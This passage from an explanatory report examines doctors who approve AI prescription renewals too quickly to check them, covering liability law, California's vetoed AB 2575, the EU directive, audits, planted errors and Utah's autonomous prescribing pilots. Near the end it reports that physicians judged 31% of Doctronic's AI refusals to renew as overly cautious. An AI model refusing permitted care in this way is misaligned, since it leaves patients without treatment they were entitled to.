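| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, but with 24 people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate one. The participants also faced no real consequences. If doctors in the control group already assumed that they were responsible, the statement may have added nothing.

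The reminders worked better, but Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was wrong. Physicians who received reminders agreed with the AI more often and revised more of their answers than the control group did, so they may have improved mainly by accepting good advice. The method also requires the doctor to make a diagnosis first. The physician with the renewal queue forms no view of her own before she sees the software's, so there would be no disagreement to trigger a reminder.

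In a mathematical model by Xiao (2026), an online medical platform decides what share of financial liability its physicians bear, and the physicians decide whether to diagnose independently or with AI. They diagnose independently when their share is above a threshold, which is lower when the possible harm is severe and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort. But the platform does best by keeping their share below that threshold. If the model is right, liability can induce independent work, but the company that sets the terms has reason to keep liability too low to do so.

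Doctors describe both careful and defensive reactions. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs. The title quotes a physician who was explaining the decision to still consult a specialist and document it. All but one said they would make an initial decision and check it against guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation. A good reviewer should do the same, but the physicians were describing an imagined case with no others waiting.

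The same physicians were wary of the tool's feedback features. One did not know what ticking a feedback box would mean in a lawsuit. Another would give the tool only text already in the medical notes. The physician who spoke of being "100%" responsible would email the medical director instead of using the built-in error report. Mansi and colleagues found that legal uncertainty could lead physicians to avoid the tool's outputs altogether.

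### What the public blames

Patients may blame the hospital as well as the doctor. In two studies published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked people to react to harmful events in hospitals. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They judged the hospital less harshly if the doctor had actively combined the AI's input with an independent assessment.

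A hospital therefore has something to gain from presenting its doctors as active partners of the AI, whether or not they are. The studies measured blame of the hospital, so they cannot show whether the blame it avoids falls on the doctor instead. A separate preprint by the same group, in which 652 British and American adults read about a delayed diagnosis, comes closer to answering that question. According to UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026), participants assigned less responsibility when AI had acted alone than when physicians were involved, and explaining the AI's reasoning did little to change their views about the physicians.

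### When the person who must answer cannot explain

If the patient on lisinopril asks why the clinic renewed her tablets, the physician can truthfully say only that the screen read "Stable, labs current". That explains the physician's click, but not why anyone thought the drug was safe. A doctor who had seen the potassium result and misjudged it could explain her reasoning and apologise for a particular mistake, and the patient could decide whether to trust her again. The patient may not even know to ask about the software. One physician who spoke to Mansi and colleagues preferred not to mention the AI, for fear of seeming no better than a computer.

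The clinic may learn just as little. If its inquiry finds only that the physician failed to open the chart, it can reprimand or replace her, but her successor will have the same queue and the same software, which will still skip scanned letters.

Lawton and colleagues also worry about the effect on clinicians. Doctors and nurses involved in a harmful error often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Many cope partly by learning from what happened. If nobody can explain the AI's error, clinicians can learn little from it except not to trust the AI.

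An error that baffles the physician may be easy for someone else to explain. If the supplier's engineers heard about the case, they could probably establish within an hour that the program never read the letter. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes health systems that are introducing ways to flag AI problems and collect the reports centrally. These methods depend on clinicians reporting what went wrong, but some of the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed were afraid to do so through the tool itself.

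American aviation has long dealt with a similar fear by letting pilots report incidents confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported in time. A hospital could promise not to punish doctors for reporting an AI error they had approved, but a patient's lawyer might still obtain the report unless the law protected it.

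## Liability: who pays when an approved AI decision injures a patient

The patient whose heart rhythm failed after the clinic renewed her lisinopril can seek compensation from the physician who approved the renewal, from the clinic, and from the software's developer. The physician's signature makes the claim against her easier and the claim against the developer harder. Suppose the clinic is in California and the patient's losses come to $400,000. Other states' laws differ in detail, but most allow the same claims.

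| Claim | What the patient must prove | How the signature helps her | How the signature hurts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the physician | The physician fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury | It shows who took on the decision | It suggests a proper review, unless the access log contradicts it |
| Vicarious liability of the clinic | The physician was negligent while working for the clinic | It ties the negligent act to the clinic's business | Hardly at all |
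| Direct negligence by the clinic | The clinic was careless in choosing the software or organising the review, and so caused the injury | 120 approvals in twenty minutes are evidence of an impossible quota | The clinic can argue that a physician made the decision |
| Product liability of the developer | The software is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Hardly at all | The developer can argue that a physician made the decision |

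### The physician and the clinic

An expert witness would tell the court what a reasonably careful physician does before renewing lisinopril, which probably includes checking a recent potassium result. The access log would show that this physician never opened the chart. Having only ten seconds for each renewal is a poor defence, because the standard of care is objective and a court could decide that a careful physician would have refused to approve 120 renewals in twenty minutes. The court could therefore hold her liable for an injury for which she deserves little moral blame.

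The patient must also show that a proper review would probably have prevented the injury. The scanned letter helps her, since a physician who read it would have stopped the drug. The defence may reply that her kidneys were already failing and that her potassium would have stayed high even without the tablets. She loses if the jury finds that explanation as likely as not.

Courts usually measure doctors against what other doctors do, so if every clinic allowed ten seconds to review a prescription renewal, a review that short might come to meet the standard of care. Courts seldom find a whole profession's custom careless, but Washington's Supreme Court did in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not expect it at that age.

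If the physician was negligent and the clinic employs her, the clinic must pay too, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability is harder to establish against many California hospitals, because the state limits when companies can employ doctors to practise medicine. Patients there may have to prove they reasonably believed the doctor was acting for the hospital.

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, as the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). The patient could argue that the clinic set an unreasonable quota and never asked which documents the software reads. This claim could succeed even if the jury sympathised with the physician and cleared her. It also fits the facts best, because the quota made any reviewer likely to miss the error that evening.

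### The developer

The patient would probably allege that the developer's design was defective and its warning inadequate. A safer design would have held any renewal while the chart contained a document the program had not read, and the developer could have built it. The developer could also have told the clinic that the program skips scanned letters, and prevented the program from writing "labs current" when it had skipped one.

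Whether software counts as a product is less certain. American courts traditionally reserved product liability for tangible goods, though some have begun to apply it to apps. According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), British courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although the Act would cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge. A patient who fails on this point can still sue the developer for negligence, but she then has to prove that the developer was careless, whereas strict product liability would require only a defect.

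Federal law can also block some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most medical AI goes through a less demanding review or, like exempt decision-support software, no FDA review at all, so its developers have much less of this protection.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

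A court applies the usual standard of care, given the information available at the time, whether a doctor follows wrong advice from an AI system or rejects advice that later proves right. She can't defend herself merely by saying that the software recommended the decision, and rejecting correct advice doesn't automatically make her negligent.

Phillips reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, nevertheless fears that doctors could face claims whether they follow an AI's advice or reject it, and that those who follow bad advice will become "liability sinks", held liable for the AI's mistakes. The two risks are not equal, though, because a doctor who follows ordinary practice has other doctors to testify for her.

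Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019 that, under the law at the time, doctors were safest if they followed the standard of care, whatever the AI advised. That would give doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. Patients would then lose the benefit of AI in any unusual cases where its advice was better than ordinary practice.

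As AI improves, the standard of care may change until a doctor has to justify ignoring its advice. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have a duty to use or rely on AI only where an institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information about it to make an informed judgement. Better average accuracy would not be enough. This limit is sensible because a physician who sees only "Stable, labs current" cannot tell whether the average is misleading for her patient.

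### What mock jurors think of the radiologist

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a 2025 experiment with 1,334 lay American adults. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who decided against the radiologist.

| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
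|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Blame rose by about 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other when the radiologist disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, blame fell slightly, but the drops could easily be chance. When participants learned how often the AI's alarms were false, they blamed the dissenting radiologist less in the brain bleed case, with a weaker effect in the cancer case.

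In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, and whose choice had harmed the patient. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting that advice and giving the standard dose brought no similar advantage, which is surprising given how much weight the law places on standard care.

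The participants read short written cases alone, whereas a real jury hears experts, sees the images and reaches a verdict together. Many claims also settle before trial, but lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do, so even an exaggerated fear of juries can affect how doctors practise. A radiologist who knows these results has reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, but less reason to look for what it missed.

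The physician in the hypothetical clinic agreed with software that was wrong. If jurors treated her like the radiologist whose AI also missed the abnormality, the software's error would do little to protect her from liability. In a 2021 US survey by Khullar and colleagues, 66.0% of the public thought physicians should be liable for errors in care delivered with AI, and 32.9% thought vendors should be. Among physicians, 57.3% thought physicians should be liable and 43.8% thought vendors should be.

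### How a developer can point to the doctor

Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor is a "learned intermediary" who is supposed to weigh the warning against what she knows about the patient. The rule makes sense for a drug with a complicated list of risks, few of which apply to any one patient.

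A developer of medical AI could ask a court to extend this rule to its software. Suppose the developer disclosed on page 40 of its manual that the program does not read scanned documents. The developer would argue that it warned a professional, who should have checked the letters. The patient could answer that a warning on page 40 is inadequate when the screen shows "labs current" every evening, and that the developer knew customers would review renewals quickly.

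A reviewer who reads nothing can make the patient's case even weaker. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the maker of an antidepressant because the prescribing doctor had not read its warnings, so a stronger warning would have changed nothing. California's Supreme Court made such claims somewhat easier in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). A patient can now win by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have declined the treatment, but this helps little if the doctor never reads the warnings. These rules apply only to claims about warnings, so a patient can still claim that the software's design was defective.

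The developer's other argument is that the physician's approval was a superseding cause, meaning a later act significant enough to end the liability of whoever was careless earlier. In California, another person's conduct generally has this effect only if it was highly unusual and the defendant had no reason to expect it. A tired physician's approval of a plausible renewal is not highly unusual, and the developer has reason to expect it, because automation bias is well known and the developer may even have advertised how fast doctors can clear the queue.

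The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, also states that a third person's failure to prevent harm is normally not a superseding cause. It makes an exception where the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to that person. Developers will rely on this exception and can cite the contract, the manual and the medical licensing laws, all of which make the physician responsible for the final decision. A presence requirement can therefore help the developer even if the physician's role was nominal.

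Suppose a jury would divide the fault equally between the physician and the developer. If the court accepts the defence of superseding cause, the developer pays nothing and the clinic pays the full $400,000. If the court rejects it, the developer pays $200,000. The patient may receive the same amount either way if the clinic is insured, but a developer that pays nothing has no financial reason to make its program read scanned letters. Patients with more serious injuries can also receive less when the defence succeeds, because California caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice claims against doctors and clinics, but not in claims against software companies.

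### The defence that AB 2575 would have barred

In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575*, 2026). The ban would have covered hospitals that chose the software as well as the companies that made it.

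LegiList's *AB 2575* (2026) shows that by March the bill contained the provision, which then covered anyone who developed, modified or "used" AI, in a clinical system or otherwise. By late April the legislature had narrowed it to clinical decision support and replaced "used" with "selected, or deployed". The final text also exempted malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so a physician sued for malpractice could still have blamed a colleague's failure to override the software.

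Liz Ortega, who wrote California's AB 2575, argued that employers pressure health workers to defer to AI software, and that the workers face legal blame for following recommendations that fail (California Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026, an analysis of the April version). A coalition of hospitals, doctors, insurers and technology companies called the bill overly broad and objected to its liability provisions, among others. The April version also contained long disclosure duties, which the legislature later removed.

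The bill would only have prevented a developer from citing a physician's failure to override the software as a complete defense. The developer could still have presented evidence about causation, foreseeability, other people's share of the fault, and the warnings it gave. A jury could therefore have assigned 90% of the fault for the lisinopril renewal to the physician and 10% to the developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979. His objections concerned the other half of the bill, which would have protected workers from retaliation for overriding or relying on the software. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered it impractical to prove that an employer had punished someone "solely" for doing so, and thought the state's Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He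 praised the bill's aims and asked the legislature to take them up again.

Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the veto message does not mention the liability provision. The message therefore leaves unclear whether Newsom opposed that provision or would sign it separately.

The veto leaves an imbalance in Californian law. An existing law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the defendant may still argue that a doctor should have stopped the AI. A developer therefore gains a possible defence if a person signs off on its system's work.

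### Finding out what the software did

To sue the developer, the patient needs to know which version of the program handled her renewal, which documents it read and what it displayed. The clinic may have kept only the finished order. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so rerunning the program a year later may not reproduce the mistake, particularly if the supplier has replaced the model.

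Glenn Cohen told The Guardian (2025) that patients could have trouble getting information about an AI product's inner workings, proposing a reasonable alternative design, or proving that the AI caused a poor outcome. The parties may also blame one another. In the lisinopril case, a list of processed documents would show within minutes that the letter was missing, which would settle the most important question. A subtler error in how a model weighed ten normal-looking results could take experts months to explain, and their fees might exceed the damages.

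American courts can penalise a company for destroying records after it should have expected a lawsuit, but they cannot as easily penalise one for never creating them. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, recommends keeping version histories and time-stamped audit trails, without which courts cannot determine what caused the harm.

More records do not always mean better evidence. Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* describes "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers design both the recommendations and the record on which their future liability depends. A program could, for instance, display "Please verify all laboratory results" beside every renewal and log that the physician saw it. The message would not give her more time or tell her which patient was in danger, but the log would look good in court. A list of the documents the program had skipped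 would be far more useful to her and to the patient's lawyer.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the clinic and the developer can shift the cost of a verdict from the developer to the clinic. It may cap the developer's liability at, say, one year's fee. It may also require the clinic to indemnify the developer, which means repaying what the developer has to pay others. If a jury ordered the developer to pay the patient $200,000, the developer would then bill the clinic for that amount. The patient would still get her money because she is not a party to the contract. Courts refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but a small clinic may have to sue to find out whether its own clause is enforceable.

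Large hospitals can bargain for better terms. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that the health care provider is currently liable in most states.

Insurers' treatment of AI matters because few doctors could pay a large judgment themselves. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* gives the malpractice insurance view that a practitioner who signs off on a wrong AI diagnosis is liable, and says insurers require notes explaining why the practitioner agreed or disagreed with the software. The physician with twenty minutes for 120 renewals could not write even one sentence about each. Whether an insurer could refuse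 to pay because the required notes are missing would depend on the policy.

Some insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI claims. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. Those policies are separate from malpractice cover, but a clinic could find that its malpractice insurer treats a wrong renewal as a software failure, its general liability insurer treats it as medical negligence, and neither wants to pay.

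Insurance can also make new liability arrangements possible. Doctronic, a company testing AI prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner this might be a sign that technology companies will accept shared liability. An insurer that expects to pay for the software's errors has reason to demand audits and charge more to cover a carelessly made product.

### What courts have decided

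Courts have so far dealt more with ordinary medical software than with AI decisions that a doctor approves. In 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed about fifty American court decisions in which patients blamed software for physical injuries, and few of the cases involved anything like a modern AI system.

*Lowe v. Cerner* is one of the more useful precedents. A failure to monitor a patient properly after surgery left her with brain damage, and the plaintiffs blamed the design of the hospital's ordering software. A doctor had entered the order, but they argued that the screen misled the user about what would happen next. A lower court ruled for the software company, but a federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022. The patient on lisinopril could similarly argue that "labs current" was misleading.

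In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, a ruling that bears on whether software is a product. The case concerned a teenager's suicide and involved no doctor, and the parties later settled, so it offers only limited guidance for medicine. In June 2026, BMJ Future Health reported that lawsuits over AI harm were before US courts, and quoted England's patient safety commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, as saying that liability had not yet been resolved. It also cited a World Health Organization survey in which only four of 50 European member states had liability standards for harm caused by AI.

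### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must change their national laws by that date. Older software stays under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software is a product. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

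If the invented clinic were in Paris and its software were new enough, the patient would have to prove that the software was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable use. The developer could argue that the program was meant for physicians who open the chart, and the patient could respond that hurried reviews are foreseeable.

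The directive also helps patients prove claims involving opaque systems. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the software was defective if the developer doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

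Under the directive, the physician's signature gives the developer little protection. A manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm, and no contract can limit what it owes her. The developer could pay her the full amount and then try to recover part of it from the clinic under national law. The directive goes considerably further than AB 2575, which would have let a jury reduce the developer's share.

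The directive does not cover medical care, so claims against the physician or the clinic still depend on national rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient injured because of a clinic's quota rather than a software defect therefore gains nothing from the new rules.

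### Four proposals and the behaviour they reward

Doctors want less of the liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on their campaign in November, shortly after the American Medical Association published a framework dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets clauses that make customers indemnify vendors. According to Tanner, the AMA's principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

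Shielding doctors completely from liability would remove one reason for them to check anything. The loss might be small where they have ten seconds per case, since nobody can read a chart in that time, even under threat of a lawsuit. But the lawyer Peter LoDuca had time to look up his citations, and a doctor who has time to check should not be able to escape liability by blaming the software. A shield would do less damage if it protected only doctors who had used the time and information they were given, or who had reported in writing that these were inadequate.

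Another proposal is to make developers liable for whatever their software does autonomously. If no doctor takes part in a renewal, the developer is usually better placed than anyone else to find and fix an error, and liability gives it a reason to do so. But the rule also gives the developer a reason to add a nominal reviewer. If one click turns an autonomous renewal into an "assisted" one, paying a physician for ten seconds of review costs less than buying liability insurance. A legislature could prevent this by treating a function as autonomous whenever the reviewer has no realistic chance to change the output, much as European data-protection regulators disregard token human review.

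*When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable* (*Nature*, July 2026) proposes a staging system based on how large a role AI has in a patient's care. The stage would help to identify who is responsible when care fails. Staging suits medicine better than a simple division into human and automated decisions, because an AI that summarises a chart does much less of the work than one that writes the prescription.

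The scheme's incentives depend on who determines the stage, and on what evidence. If the clinic chooses it in advance from a description of the workflow, the lisinopril renewal will look like a physician's decision made with AI assistance, but an auditor who looked at the queue would put the AI's share near 100%. Determining the stage afterwards would be more accurate, but then nobody could price the risk beforehand, and lawyers would argue over the stage in every case. The share of the work is also an imperfect guide to who could have prevented the harm. In a related argument about errors with several causes, Chan says that each party's marginal responsibility matters, not a label naming one of them as the cause.

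Hospital or "enterprise" liability would make the organisation that provides the care pay first, whichever of its doctors signed. The invented clinic controlled the conditions of the review, so if it had to pay $400,000 in damages over the renewal, it might compare that with the cost of improving those conditions. The patient would also have one defendant to sue instead of three that blame one another.

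However, the clinic can't repair the program, and a small practice may be unable to identify what is wrong with it. Faced with liability, a clinic might avoid AI that would have helped its patients, or demand even more paperwork from its doctors. It therefore needs a right to recover money from the developer when the software was defective, and legislators would have to prevent contracts from waiving that right. With that addition, enterprise liability seems the best of these proposals for nominal review, because it puts the cost on the party that decides whether the review is real.

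None of the four proposals determines how much anyone should pay as the software improves. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best level of liability sometimes falls steadily as the AI becomes more accurate and sometimes rises before falling, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

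## Two remedies: making review effective, or letting AI act without it

A clinic whose doctor approves AI decisions too quickly to check them has two honest options. It can change the review so that she catches a good share of the errors, or it can ask the state to let the software act without her, with other protections for patients. Better review takes more of the doctor's time. Letting the software act alone saves that time but requires strong evidence that it is safe.

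### A judgement before the AI's answer

The clinic could have the doctor read the chart and enter her own decision ("renew", "change" or "stop") before she sees the AI's. If the two differed, she would review the chart again. The clinic would also have a record of what she decides without the AI, which an approval log does not provide.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Most of the wrong overrides in Chanda and colleagues' experiment likewise came from physicians who kept their own first answer. So a doctor who commits to an answer early is less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to let it correct her own. The method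 makes most sense when she has evidence the software lacks, for example from examining the patient.

It also saves her no time, since she does the whole task before the AI contributes anything. A clinic could limit the extra time by hiding the AI's answer in only a random tenth of cases. For 120 renewals, that means 12 full decisions, or 48 minutes at four minutes each. The other 108 patients would get no better review than before, but the clinic would learn how often its doctor and its software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

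### Limits on caseload

American laboratories already have a caseload limit for a similar task. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers in Pap smears, the cell samples used to screen women for cervical cancer. Congress tightened the law the next year. Federal rules now let one person screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide. A supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it every six months.

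Some direct evidence shows that speed causes misses. In 2015 Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read 60 scans at their normal speed and 60 faster. Serious misses rose from 6 to 16, though the experiment was very small. A limit also cannot make anyone look. A doctor with four minutes per chart can still sign off after ten seconds and go home early, so a clinic would need to check the access logs too.

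At four minutes each, the 120 renewals in the invented clinic would take eight hours instead of twenty minutes. If a physician's time costs $200 an hour, each renewal would cost about $13 to review. Doctronic, the company testing AI renewals in Utah, charges patients $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A clinic competing with such a service will struggle to afford a generous limit.

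### Audits of agreements

Hospitals tend to investigate cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, because those stand out. But if both made the same mistake, the log records an agreement. Suppose 1,000 prescription renewals contain ten errors, and the doctor catches four and wrongly rejects ten sound renewals. An audit of her 14 overrides would find the patients whose renewals she wrongly delayed, but it would miss the six dangerous renewals among the 986 she approved.

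A random audit of 100 approvals would take a second doctor nearly seven hours and has slightly less than an even chance of including even one of those six. An auditor can improve the odds by adding approvals that look risky, such as those for drugs that require blood tests or those given within seconds. The random sample is still necessary, because only it gives a fair estimate of how many errors get through. The second doctor should also judge each case before seeing the first doctor's decision.

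The Pap smear rules include an audit of this kind. A senior person must recheck at least a tenth of the cases that a screener has called negative, including some from high-risk women.

### Practice without the AI

Doctors who use AI every day could spend some of their time working without it. The colonoscopy studies don't establish whether endoscopists need this. Aviation research is a better guide to what doctors should practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hands-on flying had remained fairly good, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and plan the next step. This suggests that a physician who only reviews renewals should practise deciding them from a full chart, including noticing what is missing.

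This practice may harm patients if the AI improves their care, since a day of colonoscopies without it could leave some of them with growths that would otherwise have been removed. Doctors can avoid this risk by practising on old cases with known outcomes. Nobody has established how much practice is enough.

### Planted errors

A clinic can measure its doctor's catch rate by putting deliberate errors in her queue. It could recreate the lisinopril case, including the scanned letter, with an invented patient, which keeps false information out of real charts. Whatever she clicks, the system blocks the order from going to a pharmacy, then tells her the case was a test and shows her the letter. Somebody should test the block before each batch, because if it failed, a pharmacy could receive the false order.

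Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way, with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. In a similar test in medicine, Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the women had cancer, they missed only 12%. Reviewers can therefore do much better in a test session than in their ordinary work. To show how well they usually perform, planted errors have to be rare and appear during that ordinary work.

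Suppose the clinic plants one error per evening for ten working weeks, and the physician catches 20 of the 50. Her catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. That is precise enough to show that she misses roughly half the errors or more, but not whether she has improved since last year. If she caught 80 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

The average can also hide differences between types of error. If 25 of the planted errors were wrong doses visible on the screen and 25 were in scanned letters, she might have caught 18 of the wrong doses and only two of the errors in letters. Her role would then be substantive for doses and almost entirely nominal for letters, and the clinic would know to fix the review of letters.

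One extra case per evening takes very little time. The larger drawback is lost trust, since doctors may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. If the clinic punishes low scores, doctors may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, so the clinic has to track their wrong overrides as well. Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. If a doctor with enough time and information still catches few planted errors, the clinic has good reason to doubt that her review is worth keeping.

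### Utah's pilots

Utah has begun to test what happens without that review through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state suspends specified rules for a limited trial under agreed conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each agreement, but the agency that regulates the profession also has to sign it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

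Doctronic's pilot, which the state announced in January 2026, covers prescription renewals. The patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national database. She then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the software's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

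Lisinopril is on the pilot's list of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, has the software ask the patient about her tests but does not require it to read her other doctors' records, so a patient whose hospital had never told her about her potassium might well get the renewal. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

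Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its software chooses the drug. Since 5 October 2026, the software has prescribed for mild to moderate acne in Utah, using a scan of the patient's face and the patient's medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), it may choose from eight creams and gels but may not prescribe pills. A third company, Legion Health, has an agreement for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published the conditions.

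| | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random samples each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

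Published descriptions of these stages differ. Dinsmore describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 renewals for each drug class, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts Nolla's second stage at about 500 patients.

Doctronic was still in its first stage about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A physician still approved every renewal, so the best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing had by then produced evidence only about AI under physician review.

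### Agreement with an answer already on the screen

In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

The first reviewers held back nearly one renewal in ten, so they were evidently not approving everything unread. But the second review could only raise the agreement figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first reviewers had approved. All these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

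The company's earlier claims were stronger. The state had cited Doctronic data in which the AI matched human doctors in more than 99% of cases. Critics told Axios that this figure had not been peer reviewed (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a similar figure, 99.2%, from a study that both of the company's founders co-wrote. That study compared treatment plans in 500 urgent care consultations, a different task from renewing a drug for a chronic illness. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those consultations.

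Concordance is a poor test of the software if the doctor sees its answer before deciding. Suppose physicians deciding by themselves would disagree with the AI in ten cases out of 100. If seeing its recommendation first changes their minds in five of those, concordance rises from 90% to 95%, although the software has not improved. Nolla reportedly has to reach 95% concordance before it can move to a later stage, so whether it passes could depend on what the reviewer's screen shows first.

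The doctors also work from what the software collected, so they can easily miss a symptom it never asked about. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That would be a good standard if each reviewer had questioned the patient separately, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

Physicians thought that 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the looser version would be a different program, so earlier cases would be weaker evidence of its safety.

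### What 250 clean cases can rule out

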